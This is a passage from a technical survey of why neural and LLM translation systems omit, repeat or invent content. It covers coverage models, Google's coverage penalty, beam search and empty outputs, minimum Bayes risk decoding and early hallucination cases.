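| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

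"Take heed of your own souls" is fluent and matches the style of the training text, but it has nothing to do with the source. Most of the phrase-based failures contain untranslated German words, which would alert a reader to a problem. But the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" is also obviously nonsense, and the phrase-based "And you see" gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The same difference appeared with rare words in a separate test of two systems with equal BLEU scores. The neural system correctly translated 60.1 per cent of words absent from its training data, compared with 53.2 per cent for the phrase-based one. But its errors could go unnoticed. When a German sentence said that the police had closed in on a man (*einkesselte*), the phrase-based system left the verb in German, writing "police einkesselte him", while the neural system wrote "police stabbed him". The neural system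 also dropped more source words than the phrase-based one in this test.

### Small training sets and long sentences

Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English–Spanish systems on progressively larger portions of a collection of 385.7 million English words to see how much data each method needed. With the smallest portion, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the phrase-based system 16.4. By 24.1 million words the neural system was ahead, 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the data it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Giving the phrase-based system a much larger collection of Spanish text for its language model raised its full-data score to 30.4, still below the neural system's.

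Despite the low score, some of the output was readable. The neural system with the least data translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" as *Un órgano de coordinación para el anuncio de libre determinación*, "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination", which is grammatical Spanish but has no connection to the source. A system trained on more data got nearly everything right but made the strategy Syrian instead of Republican. This version would score far better, but readers would also be more likely to believe it.

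Researchers disagreed about the sentence length at which phrase-based systems became better than neural ones. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found that the neural lead shrank as sentences grew longer and disappeared beyond about 40 words, where the phrase-based systems were better. Koehn and Knowles found that this happened at about 60 tokens. On sentences of 80 tokens or more, their neural system's output had a length ratio of 0.859, so it was about 14 per cent too short and had very probably lost content. The phrase-based ratio was 1.024.

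Van Brussel and colleagues found no such decline in Google's neural system. About 12 per cent of its words were wrong both in sentences of ten words or fewer and in sentences of at least 40, while the share in the phrase-based output rose from 24 to 39 per cent. These percentages count wrong Dutch words, so they probably exclude omissions, which the annotators marked in the English source. The neural output was 4 per cent shorter than the phrase-based output for the long sentences and less than 1 per cent shorter for the short ones. This might be because its Dutch was more concise or because it left more out.

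### Counting fluent but inadequate output

Most of these comparisons measured fluency and adequacy separately or combined them into one score. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, counted the translations that had high fluency but low adequacy. They built 36 systems to translate talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language, they trained one neural and one phrase-based system on general text, another pair on talks alone and a third pair on both.

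There was too much output for people to read, so they flagged sentences automatically:

1. A language model scored how natural the English was. The cut-off was low enough for 90 per cent of human translations to pass.
2. Two measures compared the output with a human translation. One was BLEU and the other compared the meanings of the words, using lists of numbers that represent them.
3. To find a cut-off for adequacy, the researchers paired human translations of different sentences at random. They set it so that 99 per cent of these mismatched pairs failed.
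4. An output counted as fluent but inadequate if it passed the fluency test and failed on both measures of adequacy.

Even the worst system, a neural one trained on general text to translate Chinese, produced fluent but unfaithful output less than 2 per cent of the time. The true rate may have been lower, because the fluency test tended to pass sentences that human judges considered clumsy. In one flagged case, the neural system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". Its phrase-based counterpart produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is poor English but conveys most of the meaning.

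The neural systems had the higher BLEU score in all 18 pairings with a phrase-based system, yet they consistently produced more output that was fluent but inadequate. Further training on talks reduced the problem, much more for Chinese than for Korean.

The BLEU scores also weaken the conclusion about small training sets. The systems trained on talks alone had between 114,000 and 180,000 sentence pairs, or under four million words at 20 words a sentence. Koehn and Knowles first reported a neural lead at 24.1 million words, but here the neural systems scored higher in all six languages. How much data a neural system needed evidently depended on the text and on how its developers trained it.

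The rate of under 2 per cent is compatible with the English–Dutch study's one invisible omission for every 15 sentences, because Martindale and colleagues' cut-off for adequacy catches only translations that resemble the human version no more than an unrelated sentence does. A translation that omits "would like to" or "not" passes easily. These systems rarely produced translations completely unrelated to the source, and smaller losses of meaning were more common. By 2018 a company with plenty of suitable training text had good reason to replace its phrase-based system, but it could not assume that a drop in total errors would also reduce the number that went unnoticed.

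## Omitted and repeated content: the missing coverage constraint

The coverage record of a phrase-based decoder guards against repetition as well as omission, because the decoder cannot translate a marked word twice. Ordinary neural systems keep no such record. In *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) traced both errors to the way attention works.

### How attention skips and repeats words

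An attentional network of that period went through the same steps for every word it wrote:

1. It compared its current state, a list of numbers summarising its work so far, with the numbers representing each source word, and gave each source word a score.
2. It converted the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. It mixed the source representations in proportion to the weights, and predicted the next word from this mixture, the previous word and its state.
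4. For the following word, it started again with new scores.

The network does not directly use its earlier attention weights when it calculates new ones. Tu and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence about airports, in which an ordinary neural system translated *guānbì* ("close") twice and left out *bèipò* ("be forced to"). After the network has written "closed", its state may still match *guānbì* better than any other word, so *guānbì* gets a high weight again. Because the weights are relative, *bèipò* can get a lower weight than other words at every step until the network produces the end token. The reader then learns only that the airports closed, not that they were forced to, and has no reason to question the translation.

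The network's state retains some information about earlier steps, and training strengthens its use of that information. As a result, most source words are translated exactly once, although nothing in the design requires them to be.

### A running record for each source word

Tu and colleagues gave each source word a coverage value, which starts at zero and changes after every step. In the simplest version, it is the total attention the word has received so far. A second version allows for words that need more than one English word, by dividing the total by a predicted number of target words, Φ:

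coverage = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵢ) / Φ

Here a₁ is the word's attention weight at the first step, and so on. If Φ is 2 and the word has received weights of 0.8 and 0.6, its coverage is 0.7. In a third version, a small neural network updates up to ten numbers for each source word instead of a single total.

The coverage value then becomes an extra input to the first of the four steps:

score = v · tanh(W × state + U × source word + V × coverage)

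The ordinary network uses the same formula without the last term. The system learns v, W, U and V from the training texts, so it also learns how far to lower the score of a word that has already received plenty of attention. Lowering that score automatically raises the weights of neglected words. This makes omission less likely but does not rule it out, because the network can still end the translation too early.

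The researchers trained their systems on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. Two evaluators judged the translations of 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced each one. The BLEU scores are averages over three full test sets.

| | Ordinary neural system | With ten-number coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Source words left untranslated | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Source words translated too often | 4.5% | 2.7% |
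| Adequacy | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| Fluency | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| BLEU | 28.32 | 30.14 |

Even the simple running total produced more than half of the full gain in BLEU, raising the score to 29.42. Most of the omissions were in long sentences, where the ordinary system sometimes ignored entire clauses. Adding coverage removed a third of the omissions, but the improved system still left out one source word in six.

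Coverage does not guarantee that a word is translated correctly. One test sentence included Jordan's scoring average of 24.3 points, his operation three weeks earlier, and his team's record of four wins and eight defeats since then. The ordinary system dropped the team's record, and the system with coverage restored it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8". Tu and colleagues counted the omission as rectified, though few readers would recognise that phrase as wins and defeats, and the system with coverage also put a placeholder for an unknown word in place of 24.3.

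Other researchers had similar ideas at the same time. *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a system that starts with a learned list of numbers for each source word and updates it as the translation proceeds. The system also improved Chinese–English translation.

### Google's coverage penalty

Both of these methods change the network and require training. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts them with a simpler approach, which leaves a trained network unchanged and adjusts the scores of its candidate translations. Google used this approach in the system it launched in 2016. In the month of the launch, Google's engineers listed the failure to translate all the source words as one of three inherent weaknesses of neural translation (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016).

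During beam search, their system added a penalty to each candidate's score:

penalty = β × the sum, over all source words, of log(min(total attention received, 1))

Suppose a source sentence has three words, which have received total attention of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Source word | Total attention | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 |
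| Sum | | −2.41 |

With β at 0.2, the value Google normally used, the penalty is about −0.48. Ignoring any adjustment for length, this has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by 0.62, because beam search compares the logarithms of probabilities. A candidate that covers all three words fully would score higher even if its probability were a third lower.

Because of the logarithm, the penalty is large for a source word whose total attention is close to 0, but very small for one with a total of 0.9. The cap at 1 means that a word with a total of 3 is penalized no more than a word with a total of 1, so the penalty discourages omission but not repetition. It can also lower the score of a good, concise translation. Each target word distributes exactly one unit of attention, so a translation with fewer words than its source must leave some source words with totals below 1,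 even if it omits nothing.

On an English–French development set, the penalty alone raised the BLEU score from 30.3 to 31.4. Length normalisation alone, a separate correction for the bias towards short output, raised it to 31.2 at best, and combining the two brought no further gain. The penalty did much less for a network that Google had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole translations for scoring well on a measure similar to BLEU. The best setting raised that network's score only from 32.0 to 32.2. Wu and colleagues explain that such a network has already learned to use the whole source sentence, because omissions and repetitions reduce its reward. This is plausible, but BLEU does not measure how many omitted words either method restored.

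### Attention as a record of translation

These methods use attention as evidence of which source words the system has translated, but that evidence is weak. Tu and colleagues compared their systems' attention with 900 Chinese–English sentence pairs in which people had linked the words by hand. On an error scale from 0 (perfect match) to 100 (no match), the ordinary system scored 54.67 and the best coverage model scored 50.50. The coverage model cut omissions by a third even though its attention disagreed with the human links roughly half the time.

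It could do so because training determined how much the network relied on the record. Google's penalty has no such safeguard and uses the totals without adjustment. Wu and colleagues wrote that attention alignments are unstable in deep networks and gave this as a reason not to rely on attention for copying rare words, but their coverage penalty relies on it.

Misalignment does little harm if every weight lands one position away from the right word, as in the German–English system that Koehn and Knowles examined, because an omission still leaves a gap in the totals, though in the wrong place. But the penalty is useless when the network puts heavy weight on a word without translating it. A network could put nearly all its weight on *nicht* while choosing the first English word of the tablet leaflet and still write "Take". The total for *nicht* would then be close to 1, and its penalty close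 to zero.

Tu and colleagues also tried to make attention record how much of each source word had been translated. They added a term to the training objective that penalised the squared difference between the total attention a word received and the predicted number Φ. The alignments improved slightly, but the translations became consistently worse. The researchers point out that the numbers representing a source word also carry information about the words around it. An attention weight therefore cannot be read as the proportion of that word translated.

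### Rebuilding the source

Another way to check for completeness is to see whether the source can be recovered from the translation. Tu and a different group of colleagues proposed a version of this in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction* (2016). They added a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the source sentence from the internal states of the network that writes the translation, and they used its success as a score for adequacy. If those states contain no information about *nicht*, the reconstructor should fail to produce the word and the score should fall. The score can be used both to guide training and to re-rank finished candidates.

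The weakness is that the reconstructor sees the internal states and not the translation. A network could keep *nicht* in its states, write "Take the tablets with milk" and still get a good score. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that reconstruction from internal states could be too easy, with the error soon falling almost to zero in training. Its method instead rebuilds the source from the translation itself, to stop the network from memorising the source in part of its states. A missing "not" is then more likely to affect the score.

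Results with reconstruction also depended on the training procedure. *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017) reports tests in both translation directions. In all four comparisons, training the translator and reconstructor together from the start gave a lower BLEU score than adding the reconstructor to an already trained translator. In one English–Japanese test, training them together scored 26.04, while adding the reconstructor later scored 30.76.

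### Training against omissions

Ordinary training uses only correct translations, so it includes no examples of omissions to avoid. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Word Omission Errors in Neural Machine Translation*, created such examples by deleting words from correct translations. They then trained the network to give the complete version a higher probability than the shortened one. For the leaflet, the pair could be "Do not take the tablets with milk" and "Take the tablets with milk".

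The researchers varied how many words they deleted, and also chose words by frequency and part of speech. In translation from Chinese, German and Russian into English, the method reduced omissions and translated better overall than three baseline methods. It works on the output text, so it does not need attention to show which source word each output word translates. But deleting a word from a correct sentence often makes it clumsy. A network may then learn to avoid clumsy sentences more than incomplete ones, although the omissions that matter most to readers leave sentences that sound natural.

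### Why explicit coverage fell out of use

Coverage vectors and penalties suited networks that computed one set of attention weights for each target token. The Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and soon became standard, computes many sets, each from a separate component called an attention head. In the original model, six layers drew on the source with eight heads each, producing 48 sets of weights for every target token.

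It is not obvious which of the 48 attention heads a coverage record should add up. Some may follow the links between words, while others may concentrate on punctuation or the end of the sentence. A developer can average them all, but a high average for a source word would not show that any head had used that word to translate it.

Adding a coverage vector to a Transformer would also slow its training. A Transformer trains quickly because it processes all the words of a training translation in parallel. The coverage vector for the tenth word, however, depends on the attention weights for the first nine, so the network would have to process the words in order.

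Developers probably also had less to gain from coverage than in 2016. A Transformer has better access to its earlier output because it can attend directly to every word it has already written, although this does not ensure that it translates the whole source. Google's small gain from explicit coverage after reinforcement learning had already suggested that it helps better-trained networks less. Most LLM translators have no separate attention for the source, because the same heads attend to the instructions, the source and the unfinished translation.

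### Omissions in recent systems

Omissions persisted in newer networks. According to *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022), human evaluations in various languages found both additions and omissions in neural translation, but omissions were more common. The 2018 English–Dutch comparison found the same pattern.

Newer figures come from the 2024 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation, where professional translators marked errors in the entrants' output. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) summarises these annotations for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Omissions made up 0.2 per cent of characters, excluding punctuation, in one pair and 1.1 per cent in the other.

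These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25 per cent of source words that Tu and colleagues' ordinary system left untranslated, because the languages and counting methods differ and that system learned from a small collection of texts. Still, the gap is so large that recent systems almost certainly omit much less. The remaining omissions can still matter, since a share of 0.2 per cent is equivalent to losing one five-letter word, such as *nicht*, in every 2,500 letters, or about one a page.

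### Rewarding faithfulness in LLM translators

Developers of LLM translators often improve them by preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two translations. Quality estimation usually decides which one is better. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, found that these automatic scores often favour fluent translations with something missing or invented, so training on them can reward the very fault it should correct. Their method adds a separate check for faithfulness:

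1. For each source text, the model being trained writes four translations and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, writes another four.
2. A quality estimation system scores each translation from 0 to 100.
3. GPT-4o-mini labels how well each one matches the meaning of the source. The label multiplies the score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial one, and 0.1 for no match.
4. The method combines the result with the model's own confidence in each translation, which counts for more as training goes on.
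5. It ranks the eight translations and pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The model learns from all four pairs, and from the ranking as a whole.

The middle pairs are there because omissions tend to produce middling translations, which training on only the best and worst would ignore.

One German example is a disposal notice, *Bitte nur restentleerte Gebinde dem Recycling zuführen*, which asks people to recycle only completely empty containers. The last column below shows the published scores multiplied by their labels.

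| Translation | Quality score | Label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please submit emptied containers for recycling. | 69.38 | 0.7 | 48.57 |
| Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling. | 45.48 | 1.0 | 45.48 |

The first translation omits "only", yet its quality score is nearly 24 points higher than the second's. The label reduces that lead to three points, although the model's confidence could still change the ranking. The second translation's label is also generous, since Wang and colleagues note that it omits "completely". After training, their model produced "Please only submit completely emptied containers to recycling".

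Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, estimated how much of the source's meaning each translation preserved. On texts from the 2023 contest, the average for a model with nine billion parameters rose from 96.09 to 97.87 per cent. Without the faithfulness labels it reached only 96.99, so the labels account for about half of the improvement. Human experts also judged 450 translations, chosen to include difficult cases, and the share they considered fully faithful rose from 72.67 to 89.11 per cent. All the tests paired English with Chinese, German or Japanese, which all have plenty of training text.

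Wang and colleagues note that methods using word alignment as a strict constraint often lower general translation quality. Tu and colleagues found the same in 2016 when they forced attention totals towards a target. A good translator merges some words and leaves others implicit, and a strict rule penalises these choices along with real omissions. Wang and colleagues also tested a strict version of their own labels, giving zero weight to everything except a full match. Preserved meaning rose only from 97.87 to 97.90 per cent, while the score on a learned quality metric fell from 89.67 to 89.02. They kept the graded weights, under which even a translation labelled "no match" retains a tenth of its quality score.

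## Why the most probable translation can be a bad one

Without a correction such as a coverage penalty, ranking candidate translations by probability favours short ones, which are likely to leave something out. The single most probable translation, called the mode, is often empty. Neural systems rarely output it, but only because their usual search method fails to find it.

### How beam search works

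Beam search explores only a tiny part of the space of possible translations. If the beam width is n, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty, unfinished translation, whose probability is 1.
2. Extend every unfinished translation with every token in the vocabulary, including the end token, and multiply its probability by that of the new token.
3. Keep the n most probable results, finished or unfinished, and discard the rest.
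4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the most probable translation on the list is a finished one, and output it.

A beam width of 1 gives greedy search, which simply takes the most probable token each time.

As an invented example, suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens, including the end token, and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. Suppose the model also gives the end token a probability of 0.02 at the first step. The empty translation consists of that token alone, so its probability is 0.02, which is higher than the correct translation's. The correct first token was 40 times as probable as the end token, but each of the 19 tokens after it lowered the translation's probability.

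The beam width determines whether the system outputs the empty translation. If the four most probable first words have probabilities of 0.8, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, a beam of four keeps those and discards the empty translation, so it can find the correct one. A very wide beam keeps the empty translation as a candidate. By the eighteenth token, the probability of the correct translation has fallen to 0.018, below that of the empty one, so the system outputs the empty translation.

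### Wider beams and shorter translations

In phrase-based systems, a wider beam usually improved the translation or at least did no harm. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles varied the beam width of the University of Edinburgh's neural systems in eight language directions. Wider beams found more probable translations, but quality peaked at widths from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Beyond the peak, quality fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. The effect is usually called the beam search curse, a name that comes from *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018).

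In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) tried much wider beams on a Russian–English system trained on about a million sentences. The table shows length relative to the human translations, and its last two columns show the effect of two corrections described below.

| Beam width | Length | BLEU | BLEU, length normalisation | BLEU, word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
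| 10 | 0.90 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

At a width of 1,000, 37.3 per cent of the uncorrected translations were empty, which any reader would notice. The first row is more worrying in practice, because 10 is an ordinary width and the output was already a tenth too short.

Murray and Chiang trace the problem to label bias. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a partial translation add up to one, so a model that has overrated the beginning cannot correct this later. They illustrate this with a toy system that translates *un hélicoptère* word by word and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. If it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4, it then splits the 0.6 equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each translation gets 0.2. The only option after "an" is "autogyro",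 so "an autogyro" keeps the full 0.4 and becomes the most probable translation.

The end token is the extreme case because nothing can follow it. To rank the empty translation below the correct one, the model has to give the end token a lower probability at the first step than it gives the entire correct translation. In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, the correct output was "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The end token was only the 622nd most probable first token, with a probability of roughly 1 in 24,000, but the probability of the correct translation had already fallen below that by the third token.

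### Correcting for length

The usual repair is length normalisation, which divides the logarithm of a translation's probability by its number of tokens, m:

score = log p(y | x) / m

In the 20-token example, the correct translation scores −4.46 / 20, or −0.22, and the empty one −3.91 / 1, or −3.91. Scores nearer zero are better, so the correct translation now wins easily. Google's 2016 system used a gentler version, dividing by ((5 + m) / 6) raised to an adjustable power. The word reward instead adds a fixed bonus for every token:

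score = log p(y | x) + γm

Murray and Chiang set γ automatically on about 1,000 sentences, raising it when the output was shorter than the human translations and lowering it when it was longer. Both corrections recovered nearly all the lost quality, which supports their view that the beam problem is mostly a length problem. However, the best γ varied with the language pair and the beam width, so developers have to set it again for every system. Koehn and Knowles had less success with length normalisation, which improved the best score in five of their eight translation directions but didn't stop quality from dropping when the beam was wider than about 30 to 50.

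Correcting for length does not make a translation faithful. In the version of the medicine-leaflet example where the network gives "Take" a probability of 0.6 and "Do" 0.3, the dangerous translation, "Take the tablets with milk", has an average log-probability of −0.13 per token, and the correct warning has −0.20. The dangerous translation therefore still scores higher after length normalisation, as it did before.

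### Finding the true mode

Beam search may miss the most probable translation even with a beam of 1,000. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that is guaranteed to find it. Every additional token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can discard any unfinished translation that is already less probable than a finished one.

The search starts with a threshold of 0.0115, the probability of the translation that beam search found in the example above. It then follows one possible translation at a time, trying the end token first at each point, and abandons any path whose probability falls below the threshold. When it finishes a more probable translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability. In the example, it finds the empty translation at once and raises the threshold to 0.02, then abandons the correct translation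 at the eighteenth token. When no paths remain, the most probable finished translation is the mode.

The researchers ran this search with a standard Transformer on 2,169 English–German news sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

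The most probable translation was empty for just over half of the sentences, and for nearly all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search produced good translations because it so often failed to find the most probable one. A larger, carefully optimised Transformer did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

Banning the empty translation did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. Length normalisation brought the translations found by exact search to about the right length. On the 48.3 per cent of sentences used for this test, they scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no normalisation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural models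 fail to account properly for adequacy, and that neural translation depends on "just the right amount of beam search errors".

### The model or the decision rule

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, thought this attributed too much of the problem to the model. Most sentences have many acceptable translations. If a model divides its probability among thousands of them, each gets only a little, and a bad translation can become the mode, or most probable output, by being only slightly more probable than any of them. They called this the inadequacy of the mode, and argued that the problem comes at least partly from searching for the most probable translation.

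To see what the models had learned overall, they sampled 1,000 translations of each source sentence from systems that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. In sampling, the system picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so it picks a token with a probability of 0.3 about three times in ten. On text held out from the training data, beam search output was usually too short, and the samples were closer to human translations in both length and word frequencies.

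The samples also showed that the models spread their probability thinly across many translations. For 46.7 per cent of English–German news sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. In both directions between English and German, the beam search translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the news sentences. The empty translation did not appear at all for most sentences, and where it did, it made up an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples. A model can therefore correctly give the empty translation a very low probability even when it is the single most probable output.

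This defends the models only in part. Single samples from the English–German system averaged 20.5 on news on METEOR, an automatic score, against 34.9 for beam search, so the model gave a good deal of its probability to poor translations. But when a model's most probable translation is empty, that alone is weak evidence that it has learned to translate badly, because sampling would hardly ever produce an empty translation even though a perfect search would return one for half of all sentences.

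### Why the empty translation is so probable

It is still odd that the empty translation gets even this much probability, since a model may never have seen one in training. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every pair with an empty side from their German–English training data. With a beam of 512, their system still returned an empty translation for 52.5 per cent of 200 test sentences, which they attributed to two causes.

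One is label smoothing, a common training technique that prevents overconfidence. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 1, it sets the target at 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the vocabulary. This makes each correct token slightly less probable, and the effect accumulates over the sentence. For a typical 20-word translation, the logarithm of the probability was about −8.0 without smoothing, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With smoothing it was about −10.2, lower than the empty translation's −9.41. Even so, turning smoothing off reduced the share of empty outputs only to 43 per cent. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, undid the effect of smoothing during translation and gained up to 0.3 BLEU points with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200.

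The other cause is that every translation finishes with the same end token, whatever its length. The model has to make this token very probable at one position and very improbable at all others, and some of the probability leaks into the first position. Shi and colleagues instead gave translations of each length their own end token. Empty outputs fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent, but the bias towards short translations remained, with output only 0.74 times as long as the human translations.

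A third explanation is the uncertainty of the task. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained the same kind of Transformer, without label smoothing, to translate and to correct grammar. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction did not get worse with wider beams, and beams wider than 10 always found the most probable output. An ungrammatical sentence can usually be corrected in only a few ways, and the most probable output had 40 per cent of the probability on average.

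Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode if its training data contain mistakes. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some of its training examples have one of ten bad outputs instead. If more than a third of the examples are bad, each bad output becomes more probable than each good one. With 1,000 good translations, 1 per cent is enough. Longer sentences have more possible translations, which would explain why they have empty modes more often. In a Chinese–English system, Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences grew longer, but not fast enough to offset the growing number of possible translations.

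These explanations are compatible. Uncertainty lowers the probability of each good translation, label smoothing lowers it further, and the shared end token makes the empty translation more probable than it should be. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, also link the wide-beam problem to exposure bias, a mismatch between the conditions of training and use. More encouragingly, Yoshida and colleagues found that when they fixed the output length in advance, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the length allowed a complete sentence.

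### Choosing a typical translation

Eikema and Aziz proposed replacing the search for the mode with minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that speech recognition and statistical translation had used before. It chooses the translation that is most similar, on average, to the other translations that the model considers likely. The system draws S samples, y₁ to y_S, and gives each candidate h among them a score:

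score(h) = (u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)) / S

Here the utility u measures the similarity between two translations, and is usually an existing evaluation metric. Each sample serves both as a candidate and as a substitute for a human reference. For a simple example, let u be the number of words that two translations share, divided by the length of the longer one, and suppose the system has drawn three samples.

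| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Do not take the tablets with milk | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| B. Do not take tablets with milk | 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| C. The committee will meet again on Thursday | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

The system outputs A. It would do so even if C were the most probable of the three, because the formula doesn't use the probability of an individual translation. Like C, an empty translation would do badly because it has nothing in common with the others.

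With 30 samples and METEOR as the utility, Eikema and Aziz's method averaged 26.0 METEOR points for Nepali and Sinhala, against 24.3 for beam search. For German, beam search scored higher, 37.1 to 34.4. Using METEOR both to choose and to judge the translations favored their method. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found that a system could do well on any of the paper's metrics if it used a closely related one as its utility. On text similar to the training data, the paper's version of the method came close to beam search but did not beat it.

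Minimum Bayes risk decoding was more useful when the test text covered unfamiliar subjects or the training data was faulty. Müller and Sennrich trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on four other subjects. Minimum Bayes risk decoding scored higher than beam search on two of them and produced fewer hallucinations. They counted an output as a hallucination only if it shared almost no sequences of characters with the human translation. Two unrelated English sentences usually share some, so this count probably missed many fluent but invented translations. In another test, they replaced about 10 per cent of the training translations with copies of the source. Beam search then copied the source about half the time, and minimum Bayes risk decoding less than 10 per cent of the time.

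The method works against errors that are rare among the samples and very different from the rest, but a translation with one wrong word may be common and similar to the others. If C in the table were "Take the tablets with milk", it would average 0.79, close to A's 0.86. If two of the three samples had that wording, the method would choose it.

The result also depends on which metric is used as the utility. Müller and Sennrich got translations that were too short with BLEU and usually too long with METEOR. Learned metrics such as COMET have subtler weaknesses. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET as the utility for translation between English and German, and found that it was not sensitive enough to differences in numbers and names. A system that chooses translations with COMET may therefore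 output a wrong dose or the wrong person's name even when a correct version is among its samples. Training COMET on additional artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness.

### Large language models

Large language models can also give an empty output the highest probability. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a general model from Meta, to each of 1,000 written instructions. The response was empty for 70.7 per cent of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16 and 7.7 per cent. The instructions were general requests, many with far more possible answers than a sentence has translations, so the rates for translation could be quite different.

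*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared beam search, with a beam of 5, to sampling on two LLM translators: TowerInstruct-7B, which was built for translation, and a version of Llama 3 trained further to translate. Beam search was much slower but gave consistently better translations with both models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, considers widths of 2 to 5 usually sufficient. Earlier neural systems also did well with narrow beams, so these good results do not show that the most probable translation has improved. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the loss of quality with wide beams among the limitations of beam search. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for this loss comes from a few languages with plenty of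 training data.

A beam can also be too narrow. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a small neural system for a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. When translating very short texts, the system sometimes stopped in the middle of a word. The full word was more probable than the fragment, but a beam of 4 discarded it before its score could overtake the fragment's. Widening the beam to 8 removed every such error from the developers' test set. The developers now repeat the test, which includes single words and short clauses, each time they convert the model for use.

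## Why models produce text unrelated to the source

Unlike an empty translation, a hallucination often gives the reader no sign that something has gone wrong. A bias towards short output cannot explain hallucinations, since they may be as long as correct translations. Researchers have looked for their causes in the input, the training data and the way networks learn.

### Google Translate's prophecies

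The best-known examples come from 2018, when the technology site Motherboard reported that users of Google Translate were turning nonsense into religious prophecy. *Fortune* had covered the story by 21 July in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018). Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced references to cubits and the "sons of Gershon", which resemble verses in Exodus and Numbers.

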